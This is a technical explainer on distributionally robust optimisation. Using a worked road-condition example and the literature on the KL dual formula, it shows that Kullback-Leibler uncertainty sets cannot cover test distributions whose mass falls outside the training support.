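# Why KL-divergence uncertainty sets fail in distributionally robust optimisation when test data fall outside the training support

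## Uncertainty sets, support and absolute continuity

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, or training a statistical model, when the probability distribution of future data is not known exactly. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. DRO considers a set of distributions that future data might follow, called the uncertainty set (or "ambiguity set" in many papers), and picks the model with the lowest worst-case average loss over that set. Researchers have applied it to inventory management, portfolio selection, power systems and machine learning.

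The protection depends on which distributions the uncertainty set contains. One popular set contains every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the training distribution is below a chosen limit. However large the limit, this set excludes any distribution that puts probability where the training distribution has none.

### The minimax problem

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, Z for a random data point, ℓ(θ, Z) for the loss of the model on that point, and P for the training distribution. Ordinary training minimises the average of ℓ(θ, Z) under P. DRO solves

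$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(\theta,Z)],\qquad \mathcal U=\{Q:\ D(Q,P)\le r\}.$$

Q is a possible test distribution, D measures how much Q differs from P, and the radius r is the largest difference the set allows. The inner problem is to find a fixed model's worst-case loss, which is the largest expected loss over all distributions in the set. ("Sup" is like a maximum, except that there may be no Q in the set that attains it.) The outer problem is to choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss.

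Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) explain in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that two older methods are extreme cases of this approach. If the uncertainty set contains only the true distribution, the problem becomes stochastic optimisation, which minimises an average under known probabilities. If the set contains every distribution on the possible data points, the problem becomes robust optimisation, which guards against the worst point and uses no probabilities.

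In 1958 Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order to maximise expected profit under the worst demand distribution with a known mean and variance. In 2013 Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues introduced sets that contain all distributions in a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, usually one built from historical data. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), researchers moved to neighbourhoods because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by those two values always includes some distributions that ample data would rule out. The radius of a neighbourhood, by contrast, can shrink as data accumulate.

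### Sampling error and a changed test distribution

People solve the minimax problem for two easily confused purposes. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish them by what causes the gap between training and use.

One source is sampling error. A modeller has N samples and works with their empirical distribution, which gives each sample probability 1/N. The model that performs best on those samples does so partly by chance, and its loss in use is higher than its training loss. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, and operations researchers call it the "optimizer's curse". An uncertainty set around the empirical distribution helps protect against this error. As N grows, the empirical distribution approaches the distribution that generated the samples, so the modeller can shrink the set's radius to zero, which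 reduces DRO to ordinary training.

The other source of uncertainty is a change in the world between training and use. More training data give a better estimate of P but do not bring the test distribution any closer to it. The radius therefore cannot shrink to zero as the sample grows, and the modeller must choose both the radius and the kind of set from assumptions about how conditions may change.

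If the uncertainty set contains the test distribution, the expected test loss is at most the worst-case loss over the set. Otherwise, this bound need not hold. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that existing analyses typically cover either the environment that produced the training data or the worst case over the set, and derives bounds for the shifted environment instead.

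Blanchet and colleagues also distinguish both purposes from handling contaminated training data, such as outliers and measurement errors. This contamination occurs before the modeller makes any decision. Classical robust statistics tries to correct for it, which leads to an optimistic problem that takes a minimum over distributions, where DRO takes a maximum.

### The road example

The running example is a driving model that encounters four kinds of road, each with a position on a line and a loss.

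| Road | Position | Loss | Training probability | Main test probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wet | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Foggy | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Snowy | 4 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The losses belong to one fixed model, so the example isolates the inner problem. The mean training loss is 0.5·1 + 0.3·2 + 0.2·4 = 1.9. On the main test distribution, which is all snow, the mean loss is 10. The KL divergence does not depend on the positions, but the Wasserstein distance does, because it measures how far probability must move from one point to another.

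We will use three other test distributions. "Foggier" gives dry, wet, foggy and snowy roads the probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0. "All fog" gives foggy roads probability 1. "A tenth snow" keeps the training proportions for 90% of drives and puts the other 10% on snowy roads, so the probabilities are 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.1.

### Where a distribution lives

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability 1. In the road example, the training distribution has support {0, 1, 2}. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has the closed interval [0, 1] as its support.

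The density ratio dQ/dP is the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability of each point relative to P. For the foggier distribution, it is 0.5 on dry roads, about 0.83 on wet roads and 2.5 on foggy ones. Weighting the training losses by these factors gives 0.5·0.5·1 + 0.3·0.83·2 + 0.2·2.5·4 = 2.75, the mean loss under the foggier distribution. For a distribution with one-tenth snow, this reweighting fails because the ratio on snowy roads would be 0.1 divided by zero.

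Absolute continuity rules this out. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The foggier distribution meets this condition, but the one with 10% snow does not, because snow has probability 0 under P and 0.1 under Q. The relation is not symmetric. A distribution that is all fog is absolutely continuous with respect to P, but P is not absolutely continuous with respect to it, because P also puts probability on dry and wet roads.

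In the extreme case, two distributions are mutually singular, which means they put all their mass on disjoint sets. The all-snow distribution and the training distribution are mutually singular. So are a uniform draw between 0 and 1 and a constant equal to 0.5, because the point 0.5 has probability 1 under the constant and 0 under the uniform draw.

Many distributions are neither absolutely continuous with respect to P nor singular to it. By Lebesgue's decomposition theorem, any Q splits uniquely into an absolutely continuous part and a singular part. For example, if a tenth of the test data shows snow, the training data has none, and the rest of the test data follows the training distribution, the absolutely continuous part has mass 0.9 and the singular part has mass 0.1.

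### Inside, partly outside, wholly outside

A support shift occurs when the test distribution puts probability where the training distribution has none. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) uses the term for the situation in which divergence-based sets lose their robustness. The possible shifts are easy to sort on a finite list of points, such as the four roads.

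If the test support lies inside the training support, there is no support shift, however drastically the distribution changes. In the all-fog case, for example, the mean loss rises from 1.9 to 4, but every road condition in the test data also appears in the training data.

If the supports overlap but some test mass falls outside the training support, as when a tenth of the test data is snow, reweighting recovers only part of the test loss. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved this for importance weighting, which multiplies each training loss by the density ratio, in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. They showed that if losses are positive, the weighted training loss is strictly below the true test loss whenever the test support extends beyond the training support. In the road example, each road in the training data has weight 0.9,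 so the weighted loss is 0.9·1.9 = 1.71, while the true test loss is 2.71. The difference is snow's contribution to the test loss, 0.1·10 = 1.0.

If the supports have no common point, as in the all-snow case, the weights are zero everywhere and the weighted loss is 0 against a true loss of 10. Fang and colleagues do not include this case among their four relations between the supports (equal supports, a wider training support, a wider test support and partial overlap), all of which involve some overlap. They regard the last two, where some test mass lies outside the training support, as increasingly common because of biased data collection. For example, the training set may lack some subclasses of a class of objects. They also warn that standard two-sample tests are poor at telling whether a shift involves the support, because they come out positive for any sizeable shift.

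### Equal supports are not enough

On a finite set of points, Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P exactly when the support of Q lies inside the support of P. On a continuous space, absolute continuity still implies this inclusion, because the region outside the support of P has probability zero under P and therefore under Q. The converse does not hold in general.

The converse fails, because the support of Q can lie within the support of P without Q being absolutely continuous with respect to P. Let P be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and let Q be an equal mixture of P and a point mass at 0.5. Both supports are the full interval, but the value 0.5 has probability zero under P and one half under Q, so Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P. A sensor whose readings vary smoothly during training but sometimes stick at one value in use would produce such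 a pair.

Two distributions with the same support can even be mutually singular. Suppose Q gives positive probability to every fraction between 0 and 1 and none to any other number. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, so the support of Q is again the whole interval. But the uniform distribution gives the set of all fractions probability zero, so the two distributions are mutually singular.

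The literature sometimes equates absolute continuity with having the same support, as when Wen and Yang write that divergence-based sets require every member to share the support of the central distribution. Neither condition implies the other. The all-fog distribution is absolutely continuous but has a smaller support, while the coin-toss distribution has the same support but is not absolutely continuous. The distinction also matters in practice. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) considers a KL set centred on an empirical distribution when the true distribution is continuous. The true distribution gives probability zero to the finite set of samples, so the two distributions are mutually singular even without a shift.

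### The KL divergence

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\int \log\frac{dQ}{dP}\;dQ & \text{if } Q \text{ is absolutely continuous with respect to } P,\\[4pt] +\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The KL divergence of Q from P is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. For distributions on a list of points, it is the sum of q·log(q/p) over the points, where a point with q = 0 contributes nothing. With natural logarithms, the foggier distribution gives 0.25·log(0.5) + 0.25·log(0.83) + 0.5·log(2.5), or about 0.24. The divergence can be finite only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, but this is not always sufficient, because on an infinite space the average of the logarithm can still be infinite.

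| Test distribution Q | Mean loss | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggier | 2.75 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| All fog | 4 | 1.61 | ∞ |
| A tenth snow | 2.71 | ∞ | 0.11 |
| All snow | 10 | ∞ | ∞ |

The foggier distribution and the one with a tenth snow are almost equally bad for the model, with mean losses of 2.75 and 2.71, but the KL divergence is 0.24 for the first and infinite for the second. It would be infinite even if only one test drive in a million were snowy. A trace of snow in training would make it finite. If P gave snow a probability of 0.001, the snow term for the second distribution would be 0.1·log(100), about 0.46, and at a training probability of one in a million it would be only 1.15. The term grows slowly as the training probability falls, and becomes infinite only when that probability is zero.

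The last column of the table shows how much the order of the arguments matters. KL(P‖Q) is an average over the training distribution P, so it is infinite when Q lacks a road that P contains, but it can stay small when Q adds a road that P lacks. Kuhn and colleagues stress that this asymmetry gives two different uncertainty sets, depending on whether the training distribution is the second argument or the first. Here, "KL set" always means the set of all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ r, and "reversed KL" means KL(P‖Q).

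An infinite KL divergence does not measure how much of the test mass lies outside the training support. The divergence is infinite whether a tenth of the test data is snow or all of it, although the first case overlaps heavily with the training distribution and the second does not overlap at all. *Rényi divergences*, a family indexed by a numerical order in which KL has order 1, can distinguish these cases at some orders. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that two distributions are mutually singular exactly when the divergence is infinite at every order, and that an infinite value at any single order from 0 up to, but not including, 1 already implies this. At order one half, the divergence from the training distribution is about 0.11 for a tenth snow and infinite for all snow.

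Kuhn and colleagues note that every distribution in a KL uncertainty set is absolutely continuous with respect to the set's centre, meaning it gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the centre. If the centre covers only dry, wet and foggy roads, a test distribution that includes snow has infinite divergence from it and lies outside the set at every finite radius, whether snow makes up all of the distribution or a tenth of it. The worst-case loss has a convenient formula, but it is a maximum over mixtures of dry, wet and foggy roads only.

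## How a KL uncertainty set finds its worst case

The unknown in the inner problem is a whole distribution, which on a continuous space means infinitely many numbers. For a KL set, the search shrinks to a single positive number, λ. If ℓ is the loss of a fixed model, its worst-case loss at radius r is

$$W(r)=\sup_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

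("Inf" is like a minimum, except that there may be no λ that attains it.) In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu and Hong (2013) proved the formula for discrete and continuous distributions and for losses with no upper limit. The studies they built on had assumed a finite list of outcomes or a bounded loss. The right-hand side contains an average over P only, so a modeller can estimate it from training data without constructing another distribution.

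### A bound for every distribution in the set

The derivation needs one auxiliary distribution. Pick a λ for which the average of exp(ℓ/λ) under P is finite, and define Q_λ by its density ratio:

$$\frac{dQ_\lambda}{dP}=\frac{e^{\ell/\lambda}}{\mathbb E_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

Q_λ multiplies each point's probability under P by exp(loss/λ), then rescales so that the total is 1. A small λ shifts probability strongly towards high-loss points, and a very large λ leaves P almost unchanged. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) point out in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* that Q_λ has the same form as the distribution of energies in statistical mechanics, with λ in place of temperature.

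Now take any Q that is absolutely continuous with respect to P and compute its divergence from Q_λ. The logarithm splits the density ratio into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-\frac{\mathbb E_Q[\ell]}{\lambda}+\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only if Q equals Q_λ. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

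This argument, which also appears in an appendix to *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors and the Moments of Gaussian Chaoses* (2025), proves the Donsker-Varadhan formula of 1975. In its usual form, it states that log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is the largest value of E_Q[ℓ]/λ − KL(Q‖P) over all Q. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds that, for Q_λ to attain this value, the loss must have a finite mean under Q_λ.

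Every distribution Q in the uncertainty set has KL(Q‖P) of at most r, so replacing KL(Q‖P) with r in the inequality gives an upper bound on the mean loss that does not depend on Q. Each λ gives such a bound, and the lowest is the right-hand side of Hu and Hong's formula, so the worst-case loss cannot exceed that value.

### Why the bound is exact

We still need a distribution in the set whose mean loss equals the bound. The inequality is an equality for Q_λ, so we only need to choose λ so that KL(Q_λ‖P) = r. This divergence is close to zero when λ is very large, and it rises continuously as λ falls. Unless r is too large for the loss, exactly one λ makes the divergence equal r.

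Minimising λr + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] over λ gives the same number, because the derivative is r − KL(Q_λ‖P), which is zero when Q_λ lies on the boundary of the set. The optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the radius.

Breuer and Csiszár reach the same family of distributions by solving the inverse problem, familiar from maximum-entropy inference, of finding the distribution closest to P with a fixed mean loss. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) uses this inverse problem with an exponential distribution as the centre, and considers only densities on a given interval with a given mean. The closest such density is again an exponential tilt, and its divergence from the centre is the smallest radius at which a KL set with this mean constraint is non-empty.

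Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, derives the formula by ordinary Lagrangian duality, using one multiplier, λ, for the radius and another for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The optimal value of the second multiplier is λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], and substituting it leaves λ as the only variable.

If the loss ℓ is Gaussian under P, with mean m and standard deviation s, the bound becomes λr + m + s²/(2λ). It is smallest at λ = s/√(2r), where it equals m + s√(2r). Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst distribution is also Gaussian, with a shifted mean and the original variance. The worst-case value is finite at every radius, even though the loss has no upper limit.

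### The worst case on the roads

In the road example with λ = 2, the dry, wet and foggy losses of 1, 2 and 4 have exponential factors of about 1.65, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying these by the training probabilities gives 0.824, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to 3.118. Dividing by this sum gives tilted probabilities of 0.264, 0.262 and 0.474, under which the mean loss is 2.684. The divergence is 2.684/2 − log 3.118, or about 0.205.

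At radius 0.205, the worst-case loss is 2.68, compared with a training loss of 1.9. Other values of λ give looser bounds at this radius, such as 2.88 for λ = 1 and 2.89 for λ = 4.

| 1/λ | Dry | Wet | Foggy | Radius | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.047 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.205 | 2.68 |
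| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.739 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.434 | 3.93 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.609 | 4.00 |

The foggier distribution of the previous section, with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, is almost exactly a tilt of P. Its mean loss of 2.75 is within a thousandth of the worst case at the radius equal to its KL divergence from P, 0.24. The Gaussian expression is a fair approximation for small radii. The training losses have a standard deviation of about 1.14, so at radius 0.047 the expression gives 2.25, compared with the exact value of 2.27.

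Snowy roads have a loss of 10, and with λ = 2 their exponential factor would be about 148, by far the largest. But snow has zero training probability, so its reweighted probability is also zero. The maximisation only reweights points in the support of P. For a continuous P, Hu and Hong likewise observe that the tilted density has the same support as P. They contrast this with many results in robust optimisation, where the worst-case distribution is concentrated on a few points.

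Shapiro shows that the worst-case value depends only on how the losses are distributed under P, so moving the foggy roads from position 2 to position 200 would not change any number in the table.

Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge the objection that every member of a KL set is absolutely continuous with respect to the centre. They judge that this is rarely a serious obstacle in practice, because one can add distributions whose expectations are close to those of existing members, which barely changes the worst-case value. This answer works for approximating a continuous distribution by a discrete one, but it does not help with the all-snow distribution, whose mean loss of 10 is far from that of any distribution in the set.

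### The ceiling

The last row of the table is a hard limit. The essential supremum of the loss, written M below, is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero under P. In the roads example, M is 4.

The worst-case loss over a KL set is at most M, whatever the radius. The loss exceeds M with probability zero under P. Every Q in the set is absolutely continuous with respect to P, so the same is true under Q, and the mean loss under Q is therefore at most M.

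Whether the worst-case loss reaches M depends on κ, the probability that P gives to the points where the loss equals M. If κ is positive, the distribution closest to P in KL divergence with a mean loss of M keeps only those points and multiplies their probabilities by 1/κ. Its divergence from P is log(1/κ), so the worst-case loss stays below M while r is smaller than log(1/κ) and equals M from there on. In the roads example, κ is 0.2, so the worst-case loss is 4 at every radius from log 5 (about 1.61) upwards. If κ is zero, as for a loss spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss approaches M as the radius grows but never reaches it.

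With N equally weighted samples and a single largest loss, κ is 1/N, and the worst-case loss reaches the largest sample loss at radius log N. This radius is about 6.9 for a thousand samples and 13.8 for a million. No distribution on those N samples can have a KL divergence larger than log N, so at this radius the uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the samples, and a larger radius adds nothing.

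Hu and Hong's formula also covers this regime, but the bound is tightest in the limit as λ goes to zero. For the roads at radius 2, the bound is 4.21 at λ = 0.5 and 4.04 at λ = 0.1, and it approaches 4 as λ shrinks further. In general, λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] tends to the essential supremum M as λ goes to zero, so the bound does too.

### When the worst-case loss is infinite

If the loss has no upper limit, M is infinite and does not bound the worst-case loss, but the Gaussian case shows that the worst-case loss may still be finite. It is finite at every radius if E_P[exp(sℓ)] is finite for at least one s above zero, because setting λ = 1/s then gives a finite bound. Hu and Hong call this condition a light right tail. If no such s exists, the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius. Hu and Hong prove this, as do Breuer and Csiszár.

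The reason can be seen in a mixture Q that gives weight 1 − ε to P and weight ε to P conditioned on losses above n. If losses exceed n with probability p under P, the divergence of Q from P is at most ε·log(1/p), while the mean loss rises by at least about ε·n. When tail probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, log(1/p) grows more slowly than n. Shrinking ε in proportion to 1/log(1/p) as n grows therefore keeps the divergence bounded while the mean loss rises without limit.

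A Pareto loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1, has a mean of 2. With a radius of 0.01 and n at one million, ε can be about 0.00036, which raises the mean loss of the mixture above 700. With n at one billion, ε falls only to about 0.00024, and the mean is above 480,000. For an exponential loss, by contrast, log(1/p) grows as fast as n, so the gain stays bounded.

In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) classify common models by whether their KL worst case is finite. It is finite for normal and exponential losses, with the exponential on the boundary. Every KL set around a lognormal or Pareto model, or a Weibull model with shape parameter below 1, contains distributions with no finite mean. One of their examples, a Weibull model of solar particle events used in planning spacecraft, has a shape parameter of about 0.40 and therefore an infinite KL worst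 case.

Kruse and colleagues regard an infinite worst case as too pessimistic unless one accepts that the true mean may be infinite. Cutting off the model at some maximum loss makes the worst case finite, but they object that the cut-off point is somewhat arbitrary. They propose replacing KL with divergences that exclude distributions whose mean is infinite.

Breuer and Csiszár identify a borderline case between light and heavy tails, in which E_P[exp(sℓ)] is finite up to and including some largest exponent s*, and the tilted distribution at s* still has a finite mean. A density proportional to exp(−x)/x³ for x above 1 is an example, with s* = 1. In this case, the divergence of the tilted distributions from P has an upper limit. When the radius exceeds that limit, the worst-case loss is still finite and Hu and Hong's formula still gives it, with λ = 1/s*, but no distribution in the set attains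 it. Hu and Hong's proof does not cover this case because they assume that the derivative is zero at the best λ.

The worst-case expected loss around an empirical distribution is always finite. The distribution has only N losses, so every exponential moment is finite and the worst-case expected loss is at most the largest loss. But if the samples come from a Pareto distribution and the radius stays fixed, the worst-case expected loss grows without limit as N increases, because the largest losses keep growing.

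The distributions that drive a Pareto worst case to infinity all lie inside the support of P, and the value is infinite even if the test distribution is P itself. A support shift puts the test distribution outside the uncertainty set but does not change the worst-case loss, which is at most 4 in the road example. Anyone who claims that the objective becomes infinite when the supports differ is confusing an infinite divergence with an infinite expected loss.

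### Why the method is popular

The formula replaces a minimax problem with a single minimisation. To train a model with parameters θ on N samples, one minimises

$$\lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\ell(\theta,Z_i)/\lambda}\Big)$$

over θ and λ together. Compared with ordinary training, this adds one variable, whatever the number of samples. Hu and Hong show that if the loss is convex in θ, the whole expression is convex in θ and λ jointly, so standard solvers can find the global minimum. They also show that, for light tails, the solutions converge to those of the problem under the true P as N grows. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the guarantee of a global minimum is lost, but the problem still has only one extra variable.

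The formula can also be read as reweighted training. Its gradient with respect to θ is a weighted average of the per-sample gradients, with weights proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). A training step therefore looks like an ordinary one in which hard examples count for more. With λ = 2, a dry road counts about 0.53 times as much as in ordinary training, a wet one 0.87 times and a foggy one 2.37 times. Watson and Holmes (2014) describe the same tilt towards high losses in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* and note that it strengthens steadily as the radius grows. Some researchers, including the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, fix λ in advance as a penalty on divergence, so the radius no longer appears.

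The choice of radius is harder to justify, and Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidelines among the limitations of KL sets. As a reference point, they show that under P the loss exceeds W(r) with probability at most exp(−r), which follows from Markov's inequality applied to exp(ℓ/λ). A radius of 3.0 limits this probability to 5%, and a radius of log 5 limits it to 20%, which is the share of foggy drives on the roads. The bound relates r to the training distribution, but a modeller cannot use it to estimate how far the test distribution is likely to move.

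The procedure leaves the decision unchanged when the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that the mean loss is the probability of failure. The exponential then takes only two values, and every failure receives the same extra weight. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) uses such a two-valued tilt, in which all outcomes up to a threshold share one factor. Hu and Hong prove that a model with the lowest failure probability under P also has the lowest worst-case failure probability, at any radius.

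The worst-case failure rate can still be much higher than the training rate. Within radius 0.1, a training failure rate of 0.27% can become 5%, so an engineer who must guarantee at most 5% over the whole set has to reach 0.27% under P. But choosing between two models on their failure rates alone gives the same result as it would without the uncertainty set. At radius r, the worst-case failure probability is 1 for every model whose failure rate under P is at least exp(−r).

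## What goes wrong when test data leave the training support

The worst-case loss W(r) over a KL set bounds the expected test loss only if the test distribution lies in the set. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) presents this bound as the usual way to assess a model's risk under distribution shift, and it identifies the same assumption behind the bound. After a support shift, the test distribution lies outside the set for every finite r.

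### Why no finite radius is large enough

The infinite value of KL(Q‖P) after a support shift may look like a mere convention, but a finite value would clash with the divergence in nearby cases. Let A be an event with probability p under P and m under Q. Recording only whether A occurred throws information away, which cannot increase the divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\ \ge\ m\log\frac{m}{p}+(1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-p}\ \ge\ m\log\frac1p-\log 2.$$

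If m stays fixed while p shrinks to zero, the right-hand side grows without limit. It grows more slowly for m = 0.001 than for m = 1, but it is still unbounded, so no finite radius is large enough to include a distribution with any unseen mass.

Combining KL with another distance does not remove the restriction. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, plan power systems with an uncertainty set that limits a weighted sum of the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence. They prove that every distribution in the set gives probability only to the observed scenarios. The Wasserstein distance is never negative, so if the weighted sum is at most ρ and KL has weight β > 0, the KL divergence is at most ρ/β, which is finite.

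In extreme cases the KL set contains a single distribution. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, study a small network in which three nodes can fail and each unit of undelivered flow costs 1,000. Under the true failure probabilities, the best plan installs 100 units of capacity on every link. If the historical record contains no failures, the empirical distribution gives probability 1 to the state in which every node works. No other distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to it, so the KL set contains only that distribution at any finite radius, and DRO returns the same plan as ordinary optimisation.

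A test distribution outside the set may have a low loss, but nothing guarantees that its loss is below the worst-case loss W(r). When snow makes up a tenth of the test distribution, the mean test loss on the roads is 2.71. This is slightly above the worst-case loss of 2.68 at radius 0.205 and well below the 3.41 at radius 0.739. The bound holds at the larger radius only because the loss on snow is 10. If it were 1,000, the mean test loss would be 101.71, and the worst-case loss would still be 3.41.

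### What is infinite and what is meaningless

Whether KL-based DRO becomes infinite or meaningless when the supports differ, as people sometimes say, depends on which quantity they mean. The table gives the relevant quantities for the all-snow test distribution, with the original snow loss and with a much larger one.

| Quantity | Snow costs 10 | Snow costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the test distribution from training | ∞ | ∞ |
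| Worst-case loss at any finite radius | at most 4 | at most 4 |
| Worst-case loss at infinite radius | 10 | 1,000 |
| Actual test loss | 10 | 1,000 |

When test data fall outside the training support, the KL divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is infinite. The divergence depends only on these two distributions, so it is infinite however good the model is.

The training objective is a worst-case loss that stays finite at every finite radius unless the training losses have a heavy tail. Its value on the roads is correct for reweighted training data, but it gives no information about performance on the snowy test because the loss on snow does not enter the calculation.

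Setting the radius to infinity makes the bound valid for any test distribution, because the condition KL(Q‖P) ≤ ∞ excludes nothing. But the training distribution then no longer matters, and the problem becomes robust optimisation over every possible point. No finite radius approximates this, however large. In the road example, the worst-case loss never exceeds 4 at any finite radius and jumps to 10 only at infinity. The guarantee at infinite radius is valid but can be uninformative. If the model predicts an unbounded quantity and the loss is the squared error, the worst-case loss is infinite for every model, which leaves no basis for choosing among them. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst-case loss is 1 for every model that errs on even one possible input. In the road example, the value of 10 is informative, but computing it requires the loss on snow, which the training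 data do not contain.

When test data fall outside the training support, the KL divergence is infinite, but the worst-case loss is infinite only if the radius is infinite and the loss has no upper limit. A finite worst-case loss is meaningless as a forecast for unseen data. The guarantee at infinite radius is also meaningless if every model receives the same value.

Researchers who propose alternatives to KL sets usually object to the restricted set, not to an infinite objective. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) warn in *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the restriction may lead to poor performance on new data. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) warn in *3D-Learning* of non-robust solutions.

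Outside the training support, an error bound that depends on the training labelling rule can be meaningless in a stricter sense. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, examine a standard type of bound, in which the test error is at most the training error plus one term for how far the inputs have moved and another for how far the labelling rule has changed. The last term averages the difference between the training and test labelling rules over the inputs. But the training distribution determines its labelling rule only on inputs that it can produce. On any other input, the rule could take any value without changing the training distribution. If the average runs over test inputs and some of them lie outside the training support, the term is arbitrary, and no amount of training data can estimate it. In the road example, the term would require the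 correct action on snow under a training distribution that contains no snow.

### Two models with the same worst-case loss

The missing snow loss also affects which model DRO selects. Take two models, θ₁ and θ₂, whose losses agree with probability 1 under P. Then

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta_1,Z)]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta_2,Z)]\qquad\text{for every finite } r.$$

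The two losses differ with probability zero under P. Every Q in the set is absolutely continuous with respect to P, so they also differ with probability zero under Q. The two models therefore have the same mean loss under every Q in the set, and the suprema of those means over the set are equal.

One model could have losses of 1, 2, 4 and 10 on the four roads, and another could have losses of 1, 2, 4 and 1,000. Their worst-case losses are identical at every radius because the models differ only on the fourth road, which is outside the training support. Whether training ends at the safer model depends on things outside the KL objective, such as the optimiser's starting point, the architecture or a separate penalty on complex models.

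A small gain on the training roads is enough to make DRO choose the more dangerous model. Suppose the second model's loss falls from 4 to 3.9 on fog but stays at 1,000 on snow. Its mean loss is then no higher than the first model's under every distribution in the set. The worst-case distributions all put some weight on fog, so KL-based DRO strictly prefers the second model at every radius. Ordinary training makes the same choice, so the KL set does no harm here, but it gives no protection against this danger either.

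In an experiment in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (Brenner and Amin, 2026), a retailer orders five products at a cost of 1 per unit before knowing the demand, and loses 100 for each unit of demand it cannot serve. The best order depends on the highest 1% of demand for each product. For any one product, a record of 16 periods has about an 85% chance of containing no demand that high. When Brenner and Amin raised the demand for all products in the test, ordinary optimisation on the 16-period record led to a median cost 643% above the optimum, and using a KL set around the record led to a median cost 647% above it. The two methods also had similar costs with longer records, up to 128 periods.

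### When a thousandth of the test data is new

The argument so far seems too harsh, because it treats a test set with a trace of snow like one full of it. If 0.1% of test drives are snowy and the rest follow the training proportions, the mean test loss is 0.999·1.9 + 0.001·10, or about 1.91. Although the KL divergence is infinite, this loss is far below the worst-case value of 2.68 at radius 0.205, so a modeller could still safely use that value as an upper bound.

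One can make this precise. Let m be the share of test mass outside the training support, and let B be an upper limit on the loss there. If the rest of the test distribution, rescaled to total 1, lies in the KL set, then

$$\text{test loss}\ \le\ (1-m)\,W(r)+m\,B.$$

When the loss is a failure rate, B is at most 1. If the worst-case failure rate is 5% and 0.1% of the data are unseen, the limit is about 5.1%, so a small support shift does little harm for losses of this kind.

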